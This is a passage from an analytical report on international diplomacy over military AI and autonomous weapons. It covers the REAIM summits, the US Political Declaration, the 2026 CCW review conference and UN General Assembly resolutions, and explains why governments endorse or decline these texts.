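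RSIS found that Pathways included two of the five recommendations, the one on law and ethics and the one on national policies, but not the binding agreement on nuclear weapons, the permanent dialogue or the expert network. RSIS thought states were wary of the dialogue and the network because new bodies cost money to sustain.

States did a little more on the expert network. In Pathways, they agreed to promote regional centres of excellence, "knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contacts, which would serve some of the same purposes without a central body. They also called on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry, so they expected more summits, though they did not make them permanent.

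The endorsers knew of the report and took note of it in their own text. The Spanish, Dutch, South Korean, Kenyan and British governments all commented on it before publication, and five commissioners presented it in plenary at A Coruña, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). The endorsers accepted the recommendations that each government could carry out in its own defence ministry and left out those that needed a treaty or a new institution.

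### A fourth summit in Nairobi

When the summit in A Coruña ended, nobody had announced a host for the next one. Later that month, RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth. It argued that any future meeting should focus on implementing limits on military AI, since states had already produced three documents.

Kenya announced on 19 June 2026 that it would host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi. It will be the first REAIM summit in Africa. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) gives the original dates as 7 and 8 April 2027. By October, the organisers had moved the summit to 14 and 15 April, about two months before the AI summit in Geneva. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) reports that the organisers want to move beyond broad commitments and help countries build their own capabilities and institutions. Kenya's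 Ministry of Defence announced on 25 October that the country's UN mission had held a preparatory event with South Korea and the Netherlands.

Harjani now thinks middle powers can sustain REAIM by themselves for at least another year. But he still thinks Kenya needs to show what the summits add now that the General Assembly also discusses military AI. He argues that REAIM is better suited than the Assembly to technical questions, such as how to test a military system or how AI affects commanders' decisions. He would like Kenya to set up working groups to write guidelines, expand the regional consultations and give companies a permanent forum. That forum would revive part of the permanent dialogue that states left out in A Coruña.

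REAIM is no longer in immediate danger of ending, but it still depends on governments volunteering to host its summits. If none volunteers after Nairobi, there could be another gap like the one after A Coruña.

### The Political Declaration

Harjani took the idea of working groups from the US Political Declaration. The State Department presented a first version of the declaration at The Hague on 16 February 2023, and Vice-President Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it. The United States was also attending the Bletchley summit, which opened that day and whose British hosts had left defence out.

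The November text has ten measures. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped to develop it, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, go through them one by one in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They explain that "military AI capabilities" covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, which accounts for some of the wording. For example, states should minimise only "unintended" bias, because an army might deliberately design a promotion system to favour people who speak a particular language.

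The measures address most of the same subjects as REAIM did in 2026. Under them, states should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure they use AI lawfully, and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences. Developers should give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it within those uses throughout its life. Armed forces should monitor systems that continue learning after deployment to make sure critical safety features still work. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for instance by switching a system off.

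Under the US declaration, people who use a system or approve its use need enough training to make their own judgement about it. This is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. The declaration also places the use of AI in military operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control", a subject no REAIM text covered until 2026. The November version contains no provision specific to nuclear weapons.

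Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state was keeping these commitments. The transparency measure requires that a country's own defence personnel can audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks point out that it gives no one else this access. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each government decides what is appropriate.

The United States wanted a non-binding text. It opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and preferred statements about how existing law applies to them, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Many other states and campaign groups wanted a treaty and did not accept voluntary good practices, however detailed, as a substitute.

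Support grew quickly at first. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports 47 endorsing states by mid-November, and the number had reached 54 by the following March. The State Department hosted the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, lists Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs of three planned working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Harjani dates the plenary to November 2024, but the law firm's note is dated 19 March, so the March date is much more likely.

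There was no second plenary under the Biden administration. Harjani writes that the United States paused all its efforts to advance the declaration after the change of government at the start of 2025. He describes a pause, not a withdrawal, so the endorsing states have presumably kept their commitments on paper. But they have lost the government that convened them and the forum where they were supposed to compare how they were carrying out the measures.

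### How these texts differ from those of the AI summits

The military texts cover the people who use a system in more detail than the AI summits' declarations do. The Bletchley Declaration calls for appropriate human oversight without elaborating. Pathways and the Political Declaration address who should train the operator, what the commander needs to understand and who should investigate after something goes wrong. A defence ministry could turn much of this into orders, contract terms and training courses.

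This reflects the drafters' intended readers, who were mainly commanders, procurement officials and military lawyers. They buy and use AI that others have often built. The most specific promises at the AI summits came from the companies that build AI, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration set no limit comparable to the companies' own risk thresholds. The Blueprint's clause on nuclear weapons comes closest. The companies also promised to publish their frameworks, whereas armed forces can keep most of their testing secret and still comply with the military texts.

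The two sets of texts have begun to cover some of the same subjects. At The Hague, states acknowledged that AI develops mainly in the civilian sector. Three years later, in REAIM's Pathways, they warned that rapid advances, possibly including artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, might outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. Participants at Bletchley had discussed a similar worry about frontier AI.

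GC REAIM argued that international efforts had concentrated either on civilian AI or on autonomous weapons and had neglected the wider strategic effects of military AI. The commissioners wanted military practice to follow tested civilian solutions where feasible, but did not think this would be enough. They also hoped lessons from military AI would inform the rules for AI in general. To help with this, they proposed an expert network that would work with the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, but states did not take up the proposal in A Coruña.

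## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

The United Nations discusses autonomous weapons and military AI in two forums. In Geneva, the talks among parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) cover only autonomous weapons, and decisions require consensus. These talks could produce binding law, but in November 2026 the parties again failed to agree to negotiate any. In New York, the General Assembly covers all military AI and decides by majority vote. It passes its resolutions easily, but they are only recommendations.

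### The CCW talks before 2026

Under the CCW, states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which is known for banning a weapon before anyone had used it, had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a similar protocol.

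Diplomats held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference then set up the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Review conferences take place about every five years and can decide to start negotiating a protocol. The sixth, in December 2021, ended without a conclusive agreement. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* lists Austria and New Zealand among the many parties that had called for a total ban, and Russia and the United States among those that had not.

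In 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (CCW, 2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. Leaving the type open made the drafting possible, because governments could work on the contents and postpone their main disagreement, over whether the result would bind them, until the end.

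Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. The cover note to the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Delegations could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally without giving up their position on the rest, but a single government could also reopen any paragraph in the final week.

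Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft by September 2025. Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch thought states would miss this deadline because they were struggling to reach consensus even on non-binding elements.

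### The text of September 2026

The GGE's report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that can kill. A system does not count if the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. A missile that steers itself towards a ship would fall outside the description if an officer chose the ship and the time of the attack. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode would probably meet the main test, because no sailor picks the incoming missile or the moment to fire. A government could still argue that a gun for shooting down missiles is not lethal in this sense.

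In May 2023 China and Russia had both objected to a similar description, so this was real progress.

The report also contains measures to help armed forces comply with international humanitarian law. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, armed forces should:

- use autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command
- set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
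- be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible
- guard against biased data and models, and against automation bias

The report adds that responsibility for using a weapon can never pass to a machine.

Much of this is also in the US Political Declaration or the REAIM texts. But the United States has stopped promoting its declaration and, like China, did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text. At the GGE, the United States, China and Russia all accepted these measures. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) notes that the GGE text is not binding, but reports that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than a decade.

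In den Bosch presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result". But Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

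Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, though it wanted additions. In a paper written after those changes, it argued that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had merely confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. It pointed out that a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not reach the final text. This supports Austria's account of what was lost in the last week.

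### What governments wanted from the review conference

The GGE's mandate was due to end in 2026. In its report, the group recommended that the parties endorse the elements at the Seventh Review Conference in November and decide there, again by consensus, how the work should continue.

The main legal dispute was whether existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Nobody at the preparatory meeting denied that humanitarian law applies to them. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control these weapons. According to Jurist, a legal news service, most governments at the conference replied that states had not designed humanitarian law for automated targeting decisions.

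The ICRC's proposal would ban any use of a weapon that behaves unpredictably, while existing law would require lawyers to ask whether commanders could direct it at a lawful target and foresee its effects well enough. Defenders of existing law can argue that it already prohibits the worst cases. Supporters of a treaty can reply that each army would be judging its own weapons, with no agreed standard for how predictable they need to be.

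In a working paper on 4 November, the United States called for a non-binding instrument, which states could use immediately without ratification and revise as technology changed. It argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It also asked for much more time, with a first version due by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

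Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". It called the CCW the best possible platform for discussing autonomous weapons and thought discussing them anywhere else would be counterproductive.

European governments agreed that the talks should continue but disagreed on how fast to move. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a new protocol within a year. Austria had told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and build on the September text, but did not say whether the result should be binding. China, which also has a large arms industry, asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

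Peru's ambassador chaired the committee preparing the conference's work on autonomous weapons, and promised to run it impartially. He said its tasks were to consider autonomous weapons and proposals for additional protocols. As chair, he was responsible more for finding a compromise than for promoting Peru's position.

The ICRC wanted a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In August it and the UN had jointly called for negotiations to start in November. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Mélanie Régimbal of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as saying that some decisions must always remain with people, above all whether to take a human life.

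The proposals and the eventual decision compare as follows.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
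| Decision of 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report for the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

### The dispute over observers

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. Russia blocked the agenda at the first session, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The dispute was mainly about the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes Russia's conditions at two smaller CCW meetings the week before. Observers would speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party complained that an observer had broken these conditions,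 the whole slot would end. The same limits would have applied to campaign groups and other observer organisations.

Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would take over powers that belonged to the president of the meeting. Panama and the United States also opposed the conditions, though the United States shared Russia's opposition to a treaty. Both smaller meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without an agenda.

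Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their November 2024 annual meeting informally after Russia refused to agree to the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers. A year later, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) noted that it seemed hard to find anyone willing to chair the review conference, which was not surprising after so many procedural disputes. Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually took on the role.

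The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the November conference. They also could not formally review how the convention was working, which is one of the purposes of a review conference. They still discussed autonomous weapons, partly in closed meetings.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the halfway point. The number of firm supporters may be lower, because Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. Even so, 98 is a large majority in a convention with 128 parties.

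Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the wording then changed:

1. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The new text would mainly clarify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".
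2. On Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol". Few of them seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is itself a framework.
3. Overnight, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The presumption then disappeared as well.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding.
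5. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second was gone.

Løvold supports a treaty, and part of his account concerns closed meetings. He reports, for example, that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected, but the result Løvold describes matches the adopted text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from arms-producing countries such as the United States and Russia.

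The majority kept making concessions because it had more to lose if the conference failed. Without a decision, the GGE would have had no mandate after 2026 and existing law, which Russia and the United States already considered sufficient, would have stayed as it was. Supporters of a treaty would have lost the only forum where those two governments were discussing one. Each concession probably looked better than no mandate, but together the concessions left very little of the original proposal.

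Russia had some reason to compromise too. It wanted the discussion to stay in the CCW, and a complete failure would have encouraged other states to take it elsewhere. This may be why it accepted a mandate to write an instrument, although it had asked for a forum for discussions.

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually changed from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible". In many other international bodies, the parties could at least have settled the agenda by vote.

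#### The new mandate

The GGE now has until 2028 to develop, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether the law needs to be further codified or developed. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet on 1–5 March 2027, about six weeks before the REAIM summit in Nairobi, and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, about ten weeks after the AI summit in Geneva.

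The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair. In 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to produce only elements, but now they want a complete text in two. They also formally endorsed the September elements. However, the group can recommend a binding protocol only if no state objects, and the two governments that resisted one in November can object again in 2028.

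Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That is true of their veto, but the United States did not get everything else it wanted. It had proposed ten meeting days a year, an explicitly non-binding text and a 2031 deadline for reporting on it. It got the ten days, but the deadline is 2028, as the majority wanted.

Whether consensus is worth its drawbacks depends partly on what a treaty without the major powers would achieve. Japan argued in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of the countries with advanced technology. If Russia, China and North Korea stayed out, a protocol would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, still urged governments to prepare a parallel process, citing the 1997 landmine treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW. Several European countries have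 recently left that treaty because of threats from Russia, so even states that join willingly may later leave.

### The General Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly's First Committee had already called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, in a resolution it approved on 29 October 2026. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

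The total had barely changed since November 2023, when 164 states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons, but the request had become stronger. In 2025 the committee had asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, with the elements complete, it asked them to go ahead with negotiations.

Three weeks after the 2026 vote, the parties in Geneva declined to do so. The General Assembly could put pressure on the CCW but had no power to instruct it. The American and Russian votes had not changed the result in the Assembly, but in the CCW either government could have blocked a negotiating mandate on its own.

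### The Dutch–Korean resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate resolution on military AI and its effects on peace and security. It covers the same broad range of subjects as their REAIM summits and has advanced slightly each year.

The first version, in 2024, led to a report that Secretary-General Guterres published in June 2025, for which France made the submission discussed earlier. The second version, resolution 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and set up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva to discuss the report and possible next steps. The third version won the support of 171 states in the First Committee at the end of October 2026, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. That committee vote is not strictly comparable with the full Assembly's vote on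 resolution 80/58.

Majority voting also let the Assembly avoid the kind of dispute over observers that held up the CCW. Resolution 80/58 opened the exchanges to the full participation of all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A government that objected could vote against the resolution but could not delay the meeting until the others agreed to its conditions.

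#### The exchanges of June 2026

The meeting took place on 15–17 June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first UN meeting of its kind. Experts from governments and universities spoke about systems that identify targets and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Klare's example of the first kind is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help find targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The GGE's description would probably not cover either kind of system if people still chose each target and decided when to attack. Discussion of such systems is a large part of what the Assembly's track adds to the CCW.

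Many participants worried that AI shortens the time people have to think before they act, which could lead to accidental escalation or more civilian deaths. Many speakers also insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. States had agreed on a broader version of that principle at REAIM in 2024 but left it out of the 2026 text.

The participants considered responses including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They did not agree on any of them, and Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures. But they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states use the following months to prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session.

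The United States did not attend, so the other participants could not question the government whose forces had just used Maven in a war. The meeting had no power to make decisions in any case. UNODA was to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

#### The "structured dialogue"

The 2026 resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, which appears to be the follow-up South Korea proposed in June. The dialogue is best understood as a more organised continuation of the June exchanges. The term does not imply negotiations, and a General Assembly resolution would not by itself make the dialogue's conclusions binding.

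A continuing dialogue may still be useful. Until 2026 the UN had no meeting where all its members could discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons, and the June exchanges lasted only three days. The dialogue would also be open to governments that have never endorsed a REAIM text.

### UNIDIR's new forum

*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes a forum on military AI that UNIDIR created and planned to open on 22 October. The forum is separate from the structured dialogue, on which the First Committee had not yet voted.

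The forum belongs to a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security that UNIDIR set up that summer. Robin Geiss, the institute's director, said it would bring together "actors from every relevant sector and all over the world", but he was vague about what they would do. In one related project, UNIDIR will consult arms companies, software developers and investors, and write voluntary guidelines for responsible industry behaviour. A second deals with armed groups, which Geiss said were already using AI to plan and carry out operations.

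REAIM and the June exchanges preceded the new body, although the Associated Press calls it the first international forum for the key players to tackle military AI. UNIDIR can do research, organise meetings and publish advice, but it cannot adopt rules for states. The most concrete product it has announced is the guidelines for companies, which could fill a gap because the REAIM texts and the Political Declaration contain little about arms companies.

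The centre also has unusually broad support. Geiss said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money. The United States had not attended the exchanges in June, and Russia had opposed binding measures there, but both were willing to fund a research institute whose guidelines are voluntary.

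## Who takes part and who refuses to sign

The United States, China and Russia have all given money to UNIDIR's new centre on military AI, but none endorsed the REAIM text of February 2026. Later that month all three endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi. This gap between the two forums is recent. In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the REAIM text, which had about twice as many endorsers as the Bletchley Declaration.

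### The record since 2023

The table lists the seven summits by date, and its endorsement figures count states. For the AI summit in Seoul, the figure refers to the ministerial statement, because only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration.

| Summit | States present | States endorsing | US | China | Russia | India | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
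| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | 20 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Yes | No | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 | 57 and the EU | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35, later 45 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
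| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 | 90 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Press reports disagree about whether China endorsed the 2023 REAIM text. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that carried Reuters' report from A Coruña, said China had endorsed neither of the two earlier REAIM texts. But the Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists China among the 57 endorsers, and Courthouse News reported at the time that China had signed and that twenty other states at the summit had not.

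The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives a total of 61 countries for the Seoul summit but does not name them. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) names the United States and the United Kingdom among the 61. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (2024) reports that China stayed out.

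Twenty-seven countries endorsed the main text of the AI Seoul Summit, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Eight of them are missing from the official list of participants, the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which names 20 governments. China is on that list but did not endorse the statement.

Counts of signatories to the Paris statement vary because organisations could sign too. An early list published with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 58 entries for states but names only 57, including the Vatican, because Estonia appears twice. The figure of 64 in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* includes bodies such as the African Union Commission.

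Some governments also sign late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) quotes an official count of 88 countries and organisations. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92, including the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Until the end of 2024, the United States endorsed the main text of every summit in both sets. Under the Trump administration, it did not sign the Paris statement in February 2025, and Reuters reported that it gave no immediate reason. A year later it did not endorse the REAIM text either. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, reports that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than they had to Seoul. In Seoul, the Pentagon's chief digital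 and AI officer, Radha Plumb, had spoken in a plenary session.

The same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and that November it asked for a voluntary text on autonomous weapons in the CCW. Its refusal to sign in A Coruña therefore does not seem to be part of a general retreat from international texts on AI, or from voluntary texts on weapons. The United States may prefer to work on military subjects in a forum where it can block what it dislikes, whereas in A Coruña it could only sign the text or decline.

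The United Kingdom endorsed everything except the Paris statement. A government spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". HRD reports a more specific complaint that the statement offered too little on global governance. Neither objection concerned defence, which the statement excluded.

### China

China has been readier to endorse civilian texts than military ones. It has endorsed three of the four AI summit texts, all except the one from Seoul, but only one of the three REAIM texts.

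The hosts of the first two AI summits gave China only partial access. At Bletchley, Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for the second day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, still attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to his ministry, but was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Seoul's organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. This may have made China less willing to endorse the result. France and India hosted broader summits, and China signed at both.

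China's withdrawal from the REAIM texts is harder to explain. China may have objected to the 2024 Blueprint's clause on nuclear weapons, but its president accepted a narrower version two months later, and China also stayed out in 2026, when the clause was gone.

A better explanation is that the texts became more specific. Government representatives in Seoul told Lee that the Blueprint was more "action-oriented" than the Hague text. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the 2026 process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. She was speaking of states in general, but her comment fits China, which endorsed only the vaguest of the three texts.

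### India and Russia

India has endorsed all four AI summit texts, but it is not on the Dutch list of signatories to the 2023 text on military AI or the list for A Coruña kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Indian government was evidently still willing to have military AI discussed, since an Indian general gave a keynote on it at the New Delhi summit. That summit opened on 16 February 2026, eleven days after the REAIM summit in A Coruña ended.

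India most likely did not endorse the REAIM text because of its security situation. It has two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and China had not accepted the text. But Pakistan endorsed it without waiting for India, so a government can endorse the text even when a rival has not.

Russia took no part in the AI summits at Bletchley Park or in Seoul and did not sign in Paris. It is also missing from the Dutch and Spanish lists. Of the summit texts in the table, it is known to have endorsed only the one from New Delhi. Since 2023 it has consistently preferred to discuss military AI in the CCW, where it has a veto, whereas at a REAIM summit the other states can finish their text without it.

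Ukraine also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and so did Iran, in the same month that American airstrikes on Iran began. These four governments seem very unlikely to agree on a text about targeting.

### The "prisoner's dilemma"

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments hold back because they face a "prisoner's dilemma". They want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do, Dawn reports. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

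Suppose two rival states, A and B, have each developed an AI targeting system. Each can restrain itself by testing the system for a year, or race by using it at once. In the table, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and the first number in each pair is A's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing, because racing gives its army a year's lead. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by racing. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. A promise to test does not solve the problem, because each side also does better by breaking the promise.

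Repetition can change the result if each state restrains itself until it catches the other racing, and races from then on. With the numbers as yearly gains, two states that restrain themselves gain 3 each per year. A state that races instead gains 4 in the first year and 2 in each later year. After two years it has 6, the same as with restraint, but after three it has 8 instead of 9. A government that looks at least three years ahead therefore does better by restraining itself.

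But this works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. A foreign government can detect a missile test by satellite or radar, but it would struggle to find out whether an army had tested new software before installing it. The REAIM texts do not provide for outside inspection.

The numbers also apply only if restraint is a sacrifice, and much of what states agreed to in A Coruña is not. An army has its own reasons to find out whether a targeting system works before relying on it. If accidents with untested systems lower a state's score by two points whenever it races, A gets 3 for restraint and 2 for racing when B is restrained, and 1 for restraint and 0 for racing when B races. Testing is then better for A whatever B does. The same is probably true of training operators. A strict limit on how fast or how independently a system may act could deprive an army of a real advantage,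 so the dilemma applies best to limits of that kind.

This explanation also accounts better for why states do not restrain themselves than for why they do not sign. The REAIM texts are voluntary, so a government could endorse one and keep racing. It might still hesitate, since its parliament or allies could later use the text to criticise it, but that would harm it much less than losing a war.

The list of endorsers also makes it hard to attribute refusals to fear of an adversary, because states threatened by Russia made different decisions. Ukraine endorsed the 2026 text while fighting Russia, which did not endorse it. Finland and Norway, which border Russia, endorsed it as well. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also border Russia, but they are missing from the 2026 list, although all four had endorsed the 2023 text.

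The dilemma also doesn't easily explain the fall in support since 2023. The United States and China were already military rivals when both endorsed the Hague text. Only 33 of its 57 endorsers are on the Spanish list for A Coruña. The 24 missing endorsers include seven of the eight Arab ones, among them Tunisia and Yemen, neither of which is an obvious competitor in an AI arms race.

Several people at the summit instead told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where the relationship was heading, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz, who served on the Global Commission on REAIM, and Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington or Beijing find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose. This explanation fits the timing much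 better. Ten more states have endorsed the text since the summit, so part of the shortfall on the day was probably hesitation rather than refusal.

Brekelmans said that how fast Russia and China were moving made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

### Ministries and companies

The AI summits mainly bring together heads of government, technology ministers and AI companies. On the first day of the 2024 Seoul summit, the British prime minister and the South Korean president chaired an online leaders' session where selected companies were to report on the safety promises they had made at Bletchley, according to the UK Government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Digital ministers met in person the next day. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a five-day summit in New Delhi attended by heads of state,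 policymakers and the chief executives of large technology companies.

Companies have been prominent from the start. The Bletchley guest list included 40 industry and related organisations, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half had their headquarters in the United States. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent.

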